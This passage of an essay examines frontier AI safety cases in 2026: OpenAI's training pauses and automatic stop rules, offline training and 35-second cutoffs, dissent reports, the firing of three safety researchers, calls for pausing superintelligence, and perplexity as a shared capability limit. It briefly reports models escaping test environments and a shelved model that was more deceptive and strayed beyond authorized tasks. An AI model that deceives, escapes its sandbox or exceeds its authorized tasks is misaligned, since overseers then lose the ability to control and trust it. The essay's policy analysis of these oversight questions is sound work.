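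On September 28, while the pause was still on, OpenAI went further and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the requirements. The documentation has to cover alignment training, the sandbox and monitoring. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If anyone finds a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to be ready to pause every run that depends on it. After a serious incident, researchers investigate how training produced the behavior, and OpenAI publishes what they find.

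The automatic pause is a small but good rule. Under the August procedure, staff were expected to stop a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. A team that was asleep or arguing could miss that deadline and leave the run going. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if no one responds.

Also on September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A pause in training delays a company's work, but here OpenAI also gave up a product it was about to sell. This is probably the best evidence that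 OpenAI's tests could change what the company did. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic also had security incidents that summer but reacted more narrowly. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training, so training it considered essential presumably continued. This is consistent with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer promises a pause when a careless rival is close behind. Both companies were responding to models that had got out of a test environment, so the difference shows how much a company's response depends on whether it thinks it has to justify continuing or stopping.

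By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had divided its safeguards into those for research, for use by its own staff and for release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. For research jobs in general, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

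If a model writes 100 tokens a second, it can produce 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, which is enough for a short program. In the half hour that staff had in August to rule out a false alarm, it could have produced 180,000 tokens. Stopping the model faster makes a safety case easier to write because the engineers have less behavior to worry about, but it doesn't help if nobody notices that something is wrong.

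### Arguments nobody can finish yet

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It says this is because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability. Developers can't be sure that last year's evidence still applies to a new model, whereas engineers can reuse most of one reactor's safety case for the next.

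AISI says more bluntly that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Its list of open problems includes how to word the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far test results generalize. The engineers in the invented example, who claimed a probability below 1 in 10,000, would have struggled to explain where that figure came from, how sure they were of it, or whether 300 planted attempts resembled anything the model would do by itself.

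Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) work on safe AI systems at the University of York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they want to rethink the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, starting from the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries.

Safety cases have also failed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe, given that Nimrods had flown for over 30 years. It also found that the firm hired as an independent adviser had supported the result without properly checking it.

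An AI company is under even more pressure to start from the conclusion, because its next product depends on it. OpenAI's guidelines include a "dissent report" to counter this. According to 卜, someone from a different team looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. This precaution takes little effort and would have been useful for the Nimrod. It works only if the dissenter has enough time and access, and if dissenting doesn't stall their career.

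If nobody can write a full safety case for a frontier model, a company that applied the standard literally would have to stop development indefinitely. OpenAI's guidelines instead require documentation that would "ideally" be as good as a safety case, which in practice means the best argument its engineers can currently make. A company could meet this much weaker requirement with a poor argument if no one had a better one. It is still better than requiring no argument, because the company has to write down its reasons before the run rather than after an accident.

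A strict rule also has costs when it works. Suppose a company takes 1,000 steps, such as starting a run or giving a model a new tool, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its reviewers stop 90 percent of the dangerous steps, but they also stop 10 percent of the safe ones because the evidence looks weak. They stop 9 dangerous steps and 99 safe ones, and let 1 dangerous step through. More than nine in ten of the stops were unnecessary. (These numbers are invented too.)

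Engineers who experience these delays will probably come to see the reviewers as an obstacle. Whether the delays are worthwhile depends on what the nine dangerous steps would have done. The company is being too careful if each would have leaked some customer data. But if one of them could have led to permanently losing control of a model, 99 delays are easily justified, and the bigger concern is the dangerous step that the reviewers missed.

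### Who judges the case

OpenAI both writes and judges its own safety cases. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September, OpenAI reported its own conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

The September guidelines make it easier for one person to stop a run. The reviewers are the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto. The senior leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. But the vetoes belong to executives of the company that wants to train the model, so an auditor who found a fatal flaw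 would still have to persuade one of them.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs conceded that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and wrote that public standards and independent verification should replace this (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for two California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules for AI auditors, including rules on their independence. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. Three days later, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

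On October 9, less than a month after that promise, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the safety-case program, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the testing nonprofit METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

The two sides give very different accounts. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

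In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny doing anything outside their jobs. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. They also say that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message but reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

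Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and some of a frontier developer's secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the firings could weaken its safety cases. An auditor with access to the building still relies on employees to point out odd results and skipped tests, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside safety organizations. That would help whichever account is true, and it would require almost nothing of the company.

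They also want OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company, and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues think frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor. If they are right, one of the main sources of evidence for a safety case is getting worse while the models get more dangerous, and an honest reviewer would have to reject arguments that were good enough the year before.

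### Stopping alone

Some people want to apply the burden of proof to superintelligence as a whole rather than to each training run. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. On this view, approving runs one by one misses the danger, because each step can look safe compared with the last while the series leads to a system nobody can control.

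OpenAI's leaders now accept part of this. Lehane wrote that "we should not pursue" AI that improves itself with no human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But Altman and Greg Brockman also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Supporters of a ban would stop until someone shows that the goal is safe, while OpenAI would continue toward the goal and stop when a particular step looks unsafe.

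The usual reply to both is that a company that stops alone lets others take the lead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

This reply is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI's two general halts totaled about 25 days, though some of its work stopped for longer, and the company was still among the leading developers in November. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for 25 days and keep its lead, but not for three years. A pause that lasts until someone can write a full safety case has no known end, because AISI and OpenAI agree that nobody can write one yet.

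The reply also assumes that the lead is worth having, which is true if the careful company could make superintelligence safe and its rival couldn't. If neither could, it makes little difference which one loses control first, and a pause at least removes one of the two attempts. People who make this reply should therefore give some evidence that their own company would do better, and that evidence would be close to a safety case.

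Employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Constantin puts the number of staff who signed at 1,134, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Korbak and colleagues also credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". The signatories wanted governments to build the means of slowing everyone down together, and didn't ask any company to stop alone. A company or country could then agree to slow down without having to trust its rivals.

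The letter shifts the problem from companies to countries but doesn't solve it. In September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI. But Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". A company that is ahead can make the same argument. By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, which their own government didn't want to impose.

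### A shared limit

OpenAI repeatedly sought agreement among developers on common standards. On September 21, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it asked for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared thresholds. Downes (2026) quotes the two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

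The second principle extends the rule OpenAI had set for its own training runs to every developer. It needs a way of telling when a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

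Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity on any text, without an expert to mark the answers. A model is also unlikely to run out of room to improve on this measure, whereas Astra scored 100 percent on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin, and has published scores for its own models.

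Used as a limit, though, it would give companies a reason to make their models look worse. A developer close to a threshold would prefer a test on text its model predicts poorly, so an outsider would have to choose the text and keep it secret. An auditor would also have to correct for the different ways companies split words into pieces. A bigger problem is that a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better. Reinforcement learning can make it more persistent, and a company can give it new tools or run 1,000 copies as a team. Anthropic's old safety margin, based on computing power, had a similar weakness.

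A limit "relative to people" is also awkward on this scale, because AI passed people at predicting text years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that even small models did better than the people tested. The first threshold would therefore need a different basis, and Altman and Brockman suggest whether people can still monitor what models do. That test is sensible, and it may apply sooner than they expect if Korbak and colleagues are right that monitoring is getting harder.

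Downes, who writes about learning technology, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a limit can move and still be real. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 also expected to loosen their rules as they learned more, but those rules included strict precautions, such as air locks, and specified which experiments needed them. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
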